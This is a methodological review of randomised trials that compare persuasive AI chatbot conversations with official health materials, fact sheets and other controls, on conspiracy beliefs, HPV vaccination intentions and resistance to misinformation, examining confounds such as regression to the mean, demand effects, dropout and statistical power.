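Just as unusually low first scores tend to rise the next time, unusually high ones tend to fall. If researchers recruit only people who gave high ratings, the group's average will therefore fall next time even if nothing has happened in between. This is called regression to the mean. If ratings in the whole population have the same average and the same spread on both occasions, the size of the fall follows from a simple equation:

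expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

Here r is the correlation between the two ratings, and the average is for the whole population, including people the researchers did not recruit. If the average is 40 and r is 0.8, people who first gave a rating of 80 will give about 72 the second time. A chatbot that talked to them between the two ratings would seem to have lowered their belief by eight points, even if it had no effect.

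In the first conspiracy experiment, participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after their conversation. The control group chatted about pets or firefighters. Its ratings rose by 1.64 points across all 15 theories, but fell by 3.32 points for the theories each person had initially rated above the midpoint. The conversations are unlikely to explain both changes, but regression to the mean would produce such a fall when only high initial ratings are counted. Among people who had argued with the model, ratings of the theories they had initially believed fell by 9.39 points. Without a control group, about a third of that fall would have been mistaken for persuasion.

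In the control groups, belief in the theory that people had described in their own words fell by only 1% in the first experiment and 3% in the second. People had just explained why they believed it, which probably made their two ratings more consistent.

Regression to the mean is not a good explanation for the flu result. Lu and colleagues did not select students by their beliefs, so unusually high and low first answers should roughly cancel out. The Hong Kong and MMR trials did recruit people with particular beliefs or intentions, but used the same rule for both groups, so both should regress by about the same amount.

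### Demand effects

Demand effects are harder to remove, because a persuasive conversation makes it obvious what the researchers want. The conversations in the conspiracy experiments lasted 8.4 minutes on average, long enough that few participants can have doubted which answer the researchers wanted.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for demand effects by telling some participants the hypothesis and checking whether their answers changed. They used five experimental designs from political science, with more than 12,000 people. Telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results, and neither did offering them money for answers that fitted it.

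Gaurav Sood gave a less reassuring explanation in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), which was that most participants had not taken in the hint. It usually raised the share who could identify the hypothesis by no more than 10 percentage points. If a hint informs one extra person in ten, and each of them shifts their answer by 10 points, the group's average moves by only one point, so a real demand effect could easily go unnoticed.

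*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) goes some way towards answering this objection. In these experiments, with 2,254 people, the hint did change what participants thought the hypothesis was. It still had no detectable effect on how they shared money in a game, judged a moral dilemma or felt about a group of people. The wider literature is less clear-cut. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies and found that such hints moved answers in the expected direction by an average of g = 0.21, though the effect varied between studies. (Hedges' g is nearly the same as Cohen's d.)

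An average demand effect of 0.21 is small compared with the effects in the conspiracy and Hong Kong trials, but not compared with the one in the flu study. Lu and colleagues report a d of 0.56, and their figures imply that they divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. Dividing by the baseline standard deviation would give a d of 0.44, and an average demand effect could account for nearly half of that.

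A chatbot may also create a stronger demand effect than a hint does. It argues with people directly, and someone who has politely conceded a point may feel obliged to give a rating to match. *Just the facts* reports a later experiment on conspiracy beliefs that provides some evidence against this. In that experiment, a model that tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence had no detectable effect. Its aim should have been just as obvious, so ratings should still have fallen if people had mainly been trying to please.

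*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of methods from experimental economics, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. Where doubts remain, it recommends bounding the effect, for example by openly pressing some participants for higher answers and others for lower ones, and treating the two results as limits. A chatbot trial could use the same method.

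### What each design removes

The three designs deal with these problems differently.

| Design | Regression to the mean | Demand effect | Effect of chatting with any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, one group | Remains if researchers selected people by their answers | Remains | Remains |
| No-message control | Removed | Mostly remains | Remains |
| Unrelated-conversation control | Removed | Partly removed | Removed |

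Comparison with an unrelated conversation removes only the part of a demand effect that comes from a general wish to be helpful. Someone who discusses firefighters and then rates a conspiracy theory again may guess that the study is about conspiracy theories, but nothing in the conversation suggests which way the rating should move. A persuasive page, like the one in the colorectal trial, would suggest a direction.

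All three designs can also involve asking the same question twice, and people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* discusses a 2021 paper by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, which found little sign that this distorts the difference between randomised groups. The finding comes from six experiments with convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit), and many participants were experienced survey-takers. It also does not apply to studies like the one on flu, which did not compare a conversation with a control group.

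The randomised trials are good evidence that an AI dialogue can change what people say they believe or intend, but not that it does so more than a leaflet would. Costello and colleagues contrast their result with a meta-analysis of earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs, which found a much smaller average effect (g = 0.16). The two results are hard to compare because the earlier attempts include experiments on randomly selected online workers, many of whom may never have believed the theory in question. A person who starts at 10 out of 100 has little room to fall, whereas everyone in the 2024 analysis started at 50 or above. A good leaflet might do much better than 0.16 among people who believe the claim it rebuts, but testing this would require randomly assigning some of them to read one.

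## Chatbots against official HPV vaccine materials

Two randomised trials have compared an AI dialogue about the HPV vaccine with written material from a government health agency. In both, the official text raised people's intentions to vaccinate about as much as the best chatbot did.

A team at the University of Pennsylvania ran the smaller study, the trial of 1,297 parents described in earlier sections. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials and Parental HPV Vaccination Intentions*. The larger study, by Xu and colleagues, recruited 7,368 Americans and used a CDC brochure. An earlier version of that study had found that the chatbot did better, so the differences between the two versions matter.

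### What parents in the Penn trial read

The Penn team recruited 825 parents in the United States, 431 in the United Kingdom and 41 in Canada through online survey platforms. Parents could take part without being hesitant about the vaccine, but their average intention score at the start was only 27 out of 100. They rated side effects, the choice being a family decision, and the child not being sexually active as the most important reasons for not vaccinating.

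The official text ran from 589 to 680 words, depending on the country. The American text came from two CDC pages that promote the vaccine with evidence such as an 88% fall among teenage girls in infections with the HPV types that cause most HPV cancers. The British page, from the National Health Service, is drier and mostly covers who can have the vaccine, where to get it and what side effects to expect. The Canadian page also covers condoms and cervical screening. The researchers found no sign that the effects differed by country, though the trial was too small to test this well.

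Parents had to wait three minutes before moving on from the text, which is about long enough to read 600 words once with some care. The researchers then asked parents how closely they had read it and promised to pay them regardless of their answer. In the first analysis of the trial, 265 of the 271 readers said they had read it carefully.

The other two groups talked with GPT-4o, also for at least three minutes. Both chatbots used the prompt described earlier, but one was also limited to replies of three short, chatty sentences. The researchers call this version "conversational", but both versions held conversations, so this report calls it the "short-reply chatbot". The default chatbot wrote an average of 821 words to each parent, and the short-reply chatbot wrote 373. Parents typed only about 60 or 70 words each, so even in these conversations they mostly read.

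Before the conversation, parents read on screen that "AI is neutral and nonjudgmental", although the model was instructed to persuade them. Readers of the official text saw no similar assurance. If the assurance made parents less wary, it gave the chatbots a small advantage.

### Effects on intentions

This table shows how far each group's intention scores were above those of the no-message group, in points out of 100, after adjustment for baseline scores. 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

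| When measured | Official text | Default chatbot | Short-reply chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) |
| After 15 days | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) |
| After 45 days | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |

The immediate effects, measured as Cohen's d using the residual standard deviation, were 0.53 for the official text, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the short-reply chatbot. Even the group that read the official text averaged only 43 out of 100 afterwards, so many of these parents still thought they were unlikely to vaccinate.

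In the direct comparison, the default chatbot was 1.4 points behind the official text, but the interval ranged from about 6 points behind to 3 points ahead. The short-reply chatbot was 5.1 points behind, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). It also gave parents less than half as much text as the default chatbot, so both the smaller amount of text and the conversational style may have contributed to the difference.

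Parents rated the default chatbot a third of a point more empathetic than the official text on a five-point scale. Their ratings of its usefulness and relatability were not detectably higher, and it did not persuade them more. Neither the two chatbots nor the official text increased parents' intentions to vaccinate their child against flu or COVID-19.

More than half of each immediate gain had disappeared by day 15, and little changed between then and day 45. At 15 days, the short-reply chatbot's effect was statistically significant and the default chatbot's was not, although the two estimates differed by only half a point. At 45 days, only the official text had a significant effect.

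Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the trial's senior researcher, told Penn Engineering that the effect of reading a CDC page "actually lasted longer" than that of the chatbot. The official text was ahead at 45 days, but by only 2.2 points over the default chatbot and 2.9 points over the short-reply chatbot, and neither difference was statistically significant.

### Vaccinations, clicks and donations

By the 45-day survey, 82 parents across the four groups had reported that their child had received at least one dose. Compared with the no-message group, the odds of vaccination were 1.57 times as high after the official text, 1.72 times as high after the default chatbot and 1.14 times as high after the short-reply chatbot. None of these differences was statistically significant.

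The abstract's statement that "No intervention increased self-reported vaccination uptake" is stronger than the data allow. The confidence interval for the default chatbot's odds ratio runs from 0.89 to 3.31. If 5 in every 100 parents would have vaccinated their child without any message, the chatbot's estimated effect would raise that to about 8, with an interval from 4 to 15. That range includes both a slight fall and a tripling, so the trial provides very little evidence about the chatbot's effect on vaccination itself. It provides equally little about whether the chatbot or the official text leads to more vaccinations, because the odds ratio for that comparison was 1.09, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.92.

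The other behavioural measures are no more informative. The odds of donating to an immunisation charity were between 1.1 and 1.3 times as high in the three intervention groups as in the no-message group, and all three intervals included an odds ratio of 1, meaning no effect. So few American parents clicked on the pharmacy link that the interval for the default chatbot ran from about a quarter of the no-message group's odds to 26 times those odds.

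### Who dropped out

About 10% of the no-message group and 13% of the official-text group gave no intention score after the intervention, compared with 19% of each chatbot group. The conversations cannot have caused all of the missing scores in the chatbot groups, because 53 of the 125 parents who gave no score never opened the survey that contained the conversation.

Across the trial, parents who did not answer had almost the same baseline intentions as those who did. They were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general, and fewer of them used AI at least a few times a week (21%, compared with 31% of those who answered).

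If the conversation drove away parents who disliked its message, the chatbots will look better than they were. For example, if the extra 6% who left the chatbot groups would have scored 20 points below everyone else, their absence would inflate the chatbots' result by a little over one point compared with the official text. Dropout would hide an advantage of the chatbots only if the parents who left were the ones being persuaded.

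### From 930 parents to 1,297

The first public account of the trial, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), analysed data from only 930 parents. A copy of the trial's registry entry published by Veeva, a clinical-trial software company, also lists 930 participants.

The researchers had left out parents who did not finish, who failed attention checks, or whom an automated test flagged as possible bots. They had also left out 133 parents who gave inconsistent initials for their child, because they might have been answering about different children in different surveys. The final paper classes the bot test and the initials check as post-trial additions to the registered plan.

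Such rules can remove careless answers, but they can also make randomly assigned groups less comparable if they remove different kinds of people from each group. The final paper therefore uses an intention-to-treat analysis of all 1,297 parents, with multiple imputation for the missing answers. This choice hardly changes the immediate results. The table shows how far each group scored above the group that received no message.

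| Analysis | Official text | Default chatbot | Short-reply chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 930 parents, first preprint | 12.3 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,297 parents, multiple imputation | 13.5 | 12.1 | 8.4 |
| Inverse weighting | 12.8 | 10.9 | 7.3 |

The follow-up results changed more. In the first preprint, neither chatbot had a detectable effect after 15 days, while the official text had an effect of 7.1 points at 15 days and 7.4 at 45 days. The official text's effect at 45 days was also significantly larger than the short-reply chatbot's, by 5.6 points. In the final analysis, that difference is about half as large and no longer significant, and the short-reply chatbot has a detectable effect at 15 days.

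The evidence that official text has longer-lasting effects than a chatbot is therefore weaker in the final analysis than it was in the preprint. The final analysis deserves more weight because it preserves the random assignment, though it requires estimating more missing answers.

### A CDC brochure and 7,368 Americans

Xu and colleagues, in *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, recruited participants in October 2025 through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for survey respondents. Participants had to have either an unvaccinated child of eligible age or no children yet, and their intention to vaccinate had to be below 75 out of 100. They then read a CDC brochure, talked with GPT-4 Turbo while it tried to persuade them, or chatted with the model about something unrelated. Everyone rated separately how likely they would be to vaccinate a son and a daughter. Participants without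 children answered about a hypothetical child.

The table shows gains over the unrelated conversation, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Intention to vaccinate | AI dialogue | CDC brochure | Dialogue's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A son | 9.73 (6.89 to 12.56) | 8.04 (4.83 to 11.25) | 1.69 (p = 0.27) |
| A daughter | 7.72 (4.98 to 10.46) | 5.51 (2.52 to 8.50) | 2.21 (p = 0.12) |

Parents' intentions to vaccinate rose more for sons than for daughters with either the chatbot or the brochure, possibly because intentions for sons had more room to rise. In the Penn trial, parents of sons started at about 24 points and parents of daughters at about 33.

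The chatbot was slightly ahead of the brochure for both sons and daughters, but neither difference was statistically significant. The published p-values imply 95% confidence intervals for its lead of about −1.3 to 4.7 points for sons and −0.6 to 5.0 for daughters. A large advantage for the chatbot is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite plausible. If a health agency had decided in advance to ignore differences under 5 points, these results would pass an equivalence test, but they would fail with a 3-point margin.

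These intervals are wide for such a large trial. It recruited more than five times as many people as the Penn trial, but its estimate of the gap between chatbot and official material is only about one and a half times as precise. Either its participants' answers were noisier, or the comparison includes far fewer people than the trial recruited.

Dropout followed a different pattern from that in the Penn trial. After assignment, 11.9% of the AI-dialogue group and 14.2% of the brochure group left, compared with 5.1% of those who had an unrelated chatbot conversation. The subject is a more likely reason for leaving than the chatbot format, because the group with the lowest dropout also typed to a chatbot. This could bias comparisons of either intervention with the control, since people who leave because they dislike a pro-vaccine message are the ones a trial most needs to keep. The risk is smaller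 when comparing the chatbot with the brochure, because their dropout rates did not differ significantly. Xu and colleagues carried baseline scores forward for those who left and got similar results.

The chatbot did outperform the brochure on one measure. Significantly more people in the chatbot group raised their intentions by a large amount, such as more than 30 points. A public-health agency may value a few large gains more than many small ones.

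But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial. With several possible thresholds to choose from, some are likely to favour one group by chance. The conversation could also have produced more large gains just by making people's answers more variable, in which case it should have produced more large falls too. A new trial could settle this by registering the threshold in advance and counting large falls as well as large gains.

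### What happened to the earlier result

Xu and colleagues had posted a version of this research by April 2025 under a more confident title, *Personalized Dialogues with AI Effectively Address Parents' Concerns about HPV Vaccination*. According to the first preprint by Sehgal and colleagues, that version reported that GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did, by 4 points for sons and 3.5 points for daughters.

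The newer results come from a new experiment with a different sample, rather than a reanalysis of the old data, because recruitment took place in October 2025, six months after the earlier version became public. The population may also have changed. Sehgal and colleagues describe the participants in the earlier version as parents, whereas the new sample includes people without children.

A change in exposure time could also explain why the chatbot's lead shrank. In the earlier version, parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure but spent an average of twelve minutes with the chatbot. The new abstract gives no times for either group, so it is unclear whether the comparison became fairer. It is also unclear whether the analysis changed in other ways.

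The two results may be consistent, because the earlier leads of 4 and 3.5 points both fall inside the new confidence intervals. If the chatbot's true advantage were about 3 points, one experiment could easily produce 4 and the next 2, with only the first being statistically significant. The new experiment makes a lead of that size less certain but does not rule it out.

### Possible reasons for the different results

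Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. The Penn team planned for 431 parents per group but recruited about 324. They say 431 per group would give a 95% chance of detecting a d of 0.10, but a two-group comparison would need about 2,600 per group for that. With 431 per group, the trial could reliably detect a d of about 0.25.

The confidence interval in the final paper implies that the default chatbot would have needed a true lead of roughly 6 or 7 points over the official text for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Penn trial could therefore easily have missed an advantage like the one in the earlier version of the brochure study.

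In a rough average of the two trials, weighted by precision, the chatbot was about one point ahead of the official material, with a 95% interval from about one point behind to three points ahead. This estimate is fairly generous to the chatbot because it uses the default chatbot from the Penn trial and leaves out the short-reply chatbot, which did worse.

Low power can explain why a trial misses a small advantage, but not why the default chatbot's estimate was slightly below the official text's. The strength of the comparison material may matter. The French chatbot described earlier outperformed a 90-word control. The Penn trial's official text was at least six times as long and covered much of what a parent might ask, which may have left the chatbot with less to add.

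The effects in the two HPV trials are consistent with this. The official text in the Penn trial gained 13.5 points over its control, while the brochure in the other trial gained 8.0 and 5.5. The chatbots' gains were closer together, at 12.1 and 8.4 points in the Penn trial and 9.7 and 7.7 in the other. But the trials also had different participants and controls, and the brochure's content may have mattered as much as the time people spent on it. Even a strong page doesn't always match a chatbot. In the colorectal trial, the chatbot was about six points ahead of an expert-written page on intention to take a stool test.

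Reading time is harder to separate from the quality of the text. In the Penn trial, both formats had the same three-minute minimum. Parents spent about 69 seconds longer on average with the default chatbot than with the official text, but the chatbot did not come out ahead. In the earlier version of the brochure study, participants had roughly twelve minutes with the chatbot, and its lead was at most 4 points. Comparing these trials suggests that a chatbot's advantage shrinks when people pay proper attention to the static text. A single trial that randomly varied the reading time would test this much better.

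Sehgal and colleagues also suggest that the time between surveys could explain why their chatbots did not do better. The median gap between parents' baseline answers and their answers after the intervention was nearly two weeks. Many earlier studies collected both in one sitting, which can strengthen demand effects. This could explain why other studies find larger effects compared with no intervention. It is a weaker explanation for the results comparing chatbots with official text, because the gap was the same for both groups. It would matter there only if people felt more pressure to give the expected answer after using a chatbot than after reading a page. The Penn trial's effects compared with no message were also not small, as the official text and the default chatbot both produced larger gains than anything in the brochure trial.

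The official text did well despite a political setting that could have weakened all the interventions, and the credibility of CDC pages in particular. The Penn team collected its data between March and May 2025, when, as the team notes, the US government was putting out a lot of unreliable information about vaccines. The researchers found no sign that the official text's effect depended on trust in public health agencies, though the trial was only large enough to detect a big difference.

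The age of the models is another limit. GPT-4 Turbo came out in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, and both are now well behind current models. A newer chatbot might do better, but so might a newer model's version of the official page.

Hou and colleagues also found a benefit from an HPV chatbot in Chinese schools. Their comparison group received no intervention, so the trial did not test whether official text would have done as well.

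### Would parents read the page?

"Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Guntuku told Penn Engineering. But a page that people must keep open for three minutes may be an unrealistically strong comparison. Neil Sehgal, the study's first author, asked whether all hesitant parents would choose to spend that long on a CDC page and answered, "Maybe, maybe not; chatbots are certainly more interactive."

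The effect on a whole population depends on how many people engage as well as how much each of them changes. Suppose 20 in every 100 hesitant parents would read the official text properly if an agency sent them a link. Based on the Penn trial's immediate results, the default chatbot would have the same total effect if 22 or 23 in every 100 were willing to have the conversation, and the short-reply chatbot would need 32. Based on the 45-day estimates, the default chatbot would also need about 32. If chatbots are even moderately more inviting than web pages, they could do more good overall without being more persuasive to each person.

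This calculation assumes that people who choose to read or chat respond like paid study participants, which may be wrong in either direction. Parents who seek out a chatbot may have questions they want answered and may stay longer, as Sehgal and colleagues suggest, but they may also have already been close to deciding. The calculation also ignores people who skim the page for thirty seconds. Some of them will quickly find the one fact they needed, which may take longer with a chatbot.

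The trials give limited evidence of how willing people are to use each format. In the Penn trial, parents spent an average of about five minutes with the default chatbot, just over two minutes longer than required. Readers of the official text stayed nearly a minute past the minimum on average, so many of them were not just waiting for the button to appear, though a few people who left the window open could have raised either average. More people dropped out of the chatbot groups than the official-text group in the Penn trial, but in the brochure trial slightly more dropped out of the brochure group than the chatbot group.

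Everyone was taking part in a paid survey, so these results are a poor guide to what parents would do at home. A better test would send parents a link to either a chatbot or a page, set no minimum time, and measure the intentions of everyone who received a link, including those who never opened it.

### Trials still to report

Researchers at the University of Maryland are planning to compare a chatbot directly with a standard CDC pamphlet. The communication researcher Xiaoli Nan leads the project, which has $2.8 million in funding from the National Institutes of Health, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence*. The team does not appear to have published results yet.

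Their chatbot works differently from those in the two completed trials. Language models help to write a large set of replies in advance, and experts edit and check them. The software then analyses each message from the parent and picks the most suitable of these replies. Philip Resnik, a linguist on the project, calls this a "middle ground" between a fixed script and free generation. This design should prevent the chatbot from inventing facts, but a parent with an unusual worry may get a reply that only roughly fits.

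The team plans two randomised trials. The first will compare the chatbot with the pamphlet online in a national sample of American parents. The second will take place in clinics in Baltimore, including pediatricians' offices, where parents who change their minds may be able to act on it during the same visit.

Another planned trial will test a language-model chatbot among women and girls aged 15 to 26 in China. The registry summary, Fudan University's *Evaluation of a Vaccine Chatbot on HPV Vaccine Confidence and Hesitancy*, lists two groups and names Merck Sharp & Dohme, which makes an HPV vaccine, as a collaborator. What the second group receives will determine whether the trial can add to the comparison with official material.

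## Chatbots against fact sheets, videos and written exercises

The official pages in the HPV trials mostly cover what the vaccine does and who can have it. Health agencies also publish fact sheets that list common myths and rebut them one at a time. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, 743 people skeptical of vaccines either used a fact sheet of this kind or had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT.

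| Outcome | Fall after ChatGPT | Fall after fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in skeptical beliefs | 6.4% | under 1.9% |
| Intention to refuse a COVID vaccine | 4.3% | under 1.9% |
| Agreement with COVID vaccine misinformation | over 6% | over 6% |
| General skepticism about vaccines | not significant | not significant |

ChatGPT did better on the first two outcomes, but its effects were small. The 6.4% fall in confidence is about a third of the fall in the conspiracy experiments, and far below the 47% fall in agreement in the Hong Kong trial of health misconceptions. The effect on refusal intentions was also weaker a month later.

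It is hard to tell how fair the comparison was because the study's abstract does not give the length of the fact sheet, how long people spent on it, whether it covered each person's own concern, or how the researchers divided people between the two groups. Three rounds with ChatGPT can easily produce several hundred words about a single worry, while a 600-word fact sheet on ten myths would have only about 60 words for each.

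The abstract also doesn't mention a control group that received neither intervention. This matters little for the gap between ChatGPT and the fact sheet, but it matters a lot for the outcome on which they tied. That outcome fell by over 6% in both groups, which could mean that both interventions worked, or that neither did much and the falls came mostly from regression to the mean and demand effects.

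### Why a chatbot can win on one belief and tie on a list

If both interventions did reduce agreement with misinformation, the tie probably has to do with what each covered. A myth-busting fact sheet addresses the most common false claims, and a researcher's list of misinformation probably includes many of them. A chatbot conversation covers whatever worries the person. Suppose a trial measures agreement with ten myths on a scale from 0 to 100, and each person discusses one of the ten with the chatbot.

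| Invented trial | Fact sheet | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fall on the myth the person discussed | 6 | 24 |
| Fall on each of the other nine | 6 | 4 |
| Average fall across all ten | 6 | 6 |

The chatbot is four times as effective as the fact sheet at changing the belief that the person cared about and discussed, but the two are equally effective across the list of beliefs. A researcher would need both measures to see the chatbot's advantage on the discussed belief and how many more beliefs the fact sheet covered.

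The real results only partly fit this account. In the invented trial, the chatbot has a much larger effect on the discussed belief than on the list, whereas in the study its two effects were about the same size. The fact sheet's effects did differ, with a fall of over 6% on misinformation and under 1.9% on people's skeptical beliefs. One explanation is that the sheet did not cover many of those beliefs. For example, someone might have caught COVID twice after being vaccinated and concluded that the vaccine is useless. A sheet cannot mark that experience as a myth, but ChatGPT could have discussed what the vaccine does and does not prevent.

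Another possibility is that the fact sheet taught people the answers. Someone who has just read that a claim is a myth can repeat that without much thought, even if the claim was never a reason they refused the vaccine. They would then know more, but the beliefs behind their decision would have changed little.

ChatGPT had the strongest effect on people who worried about whether vaccines work, and a limited effect on those who mistrusted institutions. This makes sense because evidence can answer doubts about effectiveness, but much of it comes from health agencies and drug companies, so it will not reassure people who think those organisations lie.

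Neither intervention significantly changed general skepticism. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, people also became less convinced of theories they had not discussed, according to *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs* from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The vaccine result is closer to the Penn HPV trial's, in which intention to vaccinate rose for one vaccine but general hesitancy did not change.

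*Generative AI and health misinformation*, a 2026 paper on communication strategy, argues that AI has a distinctive advantage over generic lists of myths and facts because it can answer a specific misconception, such as a fear about fertility. The 743-person study gives that idea some support. The paper also cites trials as showing that dialogue improves vaccine confidence and intentions compared with static formats, but that conclusion is too broad given how well the official text did in both HPV trials.

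A better test would compare a chatbot with two fact sheets, a general one and one about the concern the person had just named. If the specific sheet worked as well as the chatbot, the chatbot's advantage over the general sheet would come from the choice of content, and an agency could get most of it with a menu of short pages.

### Inoculation by reading, writing or chatting

The studies discussed so far try to change people's beliefs, whereas inoculation tries to protect true beliefs from misinformation. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. People first see weakened arguments against their belief, with rebuttals, and later see a strong version of those arguments. In McGuire's experiments, this protected beliefs better than reading only arguments in favour of them.

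Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, tested whether a chatbot could provide the preparation. They recruited 65 people online and analysed the answers of 61. Each person completed four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, protecting nature, and dental hygiene, with a different condition in each:

- **Reading:** a five-paragraph essay supporting the true belief, on screen for at least three minutes.
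- **Writing:** an essay of at least 400 characters refuting four misconceptions, using outside sources but no AI.
- **Chatbot:** a conversation with a GPT-4o chatbot called Forty, which put the misconceptions forward and prompted the person to find evidence against them.
- **Control:** no preparation.

Unlike the chatbots in the vaccine trials, Forty mostly withheld information. When one participant asked it for sources, it replied that searching for them would make the person better at countering misinformation without help.

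After the preparation, people read a persuasive five-paragraph essay that misused citations to argue against the true belief. They rated their certainty in the belief on a 15-point scale at the start of the lesson, just before the essay and just after it. The main outcome was the change between the last two ratings, so a smaller drop means stronger resistance.

This is a within-person design, in which everyone goes through every condition. Some people are much easier to persuade than others, and comparing people with themselves keeps those differences from hiding the effect, so the study needs fewer participants. However, one lesson can affect the next. By the second lesson, participants could guess that a misleading essay was coming, which may have made them warier even with no preparation. Szabó and colleagues varied the order of the conditions so that this would not favour any one condition.

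The table shows the average fall in certainty, calculated in three ways. The middle column comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between topics.

| Condition | After the misleading essay | Same, from the model | Over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.18 | 1.72 | 2.23 |
| Reading | 1.80 | 1.27 | 0.54 |
| Writing | 1.62 | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Chatbot | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.35 |

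The chatbot did best in the first column, but only its lead over no preparation was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Its leads over reading (p = 0.07) and writing (p = 0.08) were not significant, nor was the overall test for differences among the four conditions (p = 0.09). In the model, no form of preparation was significantly better than none, and reading had a slightly better estimate than the chatbot.

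Szabó and colleagues also ran an analysis that subtracted each person's control result from their results in the other conditions, to account for how persuadable the person was. In this analysis, the chatbot did significantly better than both reading (p = 0.004) and writing (p = 0.033). But the subtraction should not affect a comparison of the chatbot with reading in the same people, because it removes the same number from both results. The average gap between the two was 1.30 points before the adjustment and 1.28 after it, so the smaller p-value must come from something else, such as a difference in whose scores the analysis included.

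The researchers removed outliers, meaning scores far outside the range that contained the middle half of scores. If most people's certainty barely moved after the chatbot, that range would be narrow, and the few people whom the misleading essay swayed could count as outliers. The averages suggest that the removals mattered. People gained 0.24 points during the conversation and lost 0.50 after the essay, so they should have lost about 0.26 over the whole lesson. The published figure is 1.35, which is possible only if the averages cover different sets of scores.

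The topic also mattered more than the method. Certainty fell by about 3.1 points in the lessons on exercise and binge drinking but by only 0.2 in the one on dental hygiene. Each person used each method for only one topic, so someone who had no preparation for the exercise essay and discussed dental hygiene with the chatbot would seem to have benefited greatly from the chatbot.

The University of Oulu announced in *Research: AI chatbot shows promise in combating health misinformation* that the chatbot had increased resistance to misinformation more effectively than reading or writing. This claim is stronger than the results justify. They provide suggestive evidence that the chatbot is better than no preparation, but do not settle how it ranks against reading and writing.

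Even if the chatbot had clearly outperformed reading, that would not have shown that conversation was the reason. The reading essay covered the same four points as the misleading essay but never mentioned the misconceptions, while the chatbot and writing conditions were built around them. Under McGuire's theory, that omission should have made the reading essay less effective in any format. A page that stated and refuted the four misconceptions would have been a closer match. Participants also read the misleading essay immediately after the preparation, although inoculation usually works better after a delay.

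### The missing comparison with video

Researchers do not appear to have published a randomised comparison of a language-model chatbot with an ordinary health video on vaccination, screening, consent to treatment or patient education. One reason is that these chatbots are new. *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) describes a literature search that found 15 chatbots promoting vaccination, only one of which used a language model. A Hong Kong system that seems more modern, described in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, combined web lessons about COVID-19 vaccines with a chatbot, but a logical algorithm structured the chatbot's dialogues.

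The nearest comparison involves breast reconstruction. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Reconstruction* reports that Kim and colleagues found patients considered "videobots" (chatbots with talking avatars) more engaging than text chatbots, but no more usable or accurate. Both versions could respond to the patient, so the study compares two ways of presenting a conversation rather than a chatbot with a fixed video.

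Studies of consent usually compare chatbots with clinicians. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, only a few of them randomised trials. In one trial, patients who could ask GPT-3 questions before a coronary angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) understood its risks better than patients who had a doctor's usual explanation, and were about equally satisfied. In another, men who used GPT-4 before a vasectomy appointment needed 7.7 minutes with the clinician instead of 10.6. The pilot trial *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* found less anxiety and better understanding among knee-replacement patients helped by ChatGPT.

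Patient-education trials have similar aims. In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) compared their chatbot with traditional health education at a Chinese hospital. *Evaluating and Validating Large Language Models for Health Education* reports that caregivers' knowledge improved in a pilot trial on a hip disorder in children.

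These outcomes are mostly knowledge and feelings, and findings about them do not easily generalize to persuasion. A patient can correctly state the risks of an operation and still think they are too high. Unlike a vaccine trial, which aims to make people more willing to be vaccinated, a consent trial has no preferred direction, because good consent should leave some patients more willing to go ahead and others less.

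Other studies have compared video with text, without a chatbot. In *Short-Form Video Informed Consent Compared With Written Consent*, 435 adolescents and young adults learned about a vaping study from a short video or a written form. Their comprehension scores were close, at 8.84 and 8.62 out of 11, though the video group did better on four questions and the written group on two. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* compared a text form alone with the same form plus a video of a physician, a video of a patient or an animation. Between 84% and 87% of people in each group got at least five of seven questions right. Only people who had agreed to join the study took the test, so it might have missed an effect on those who declined.

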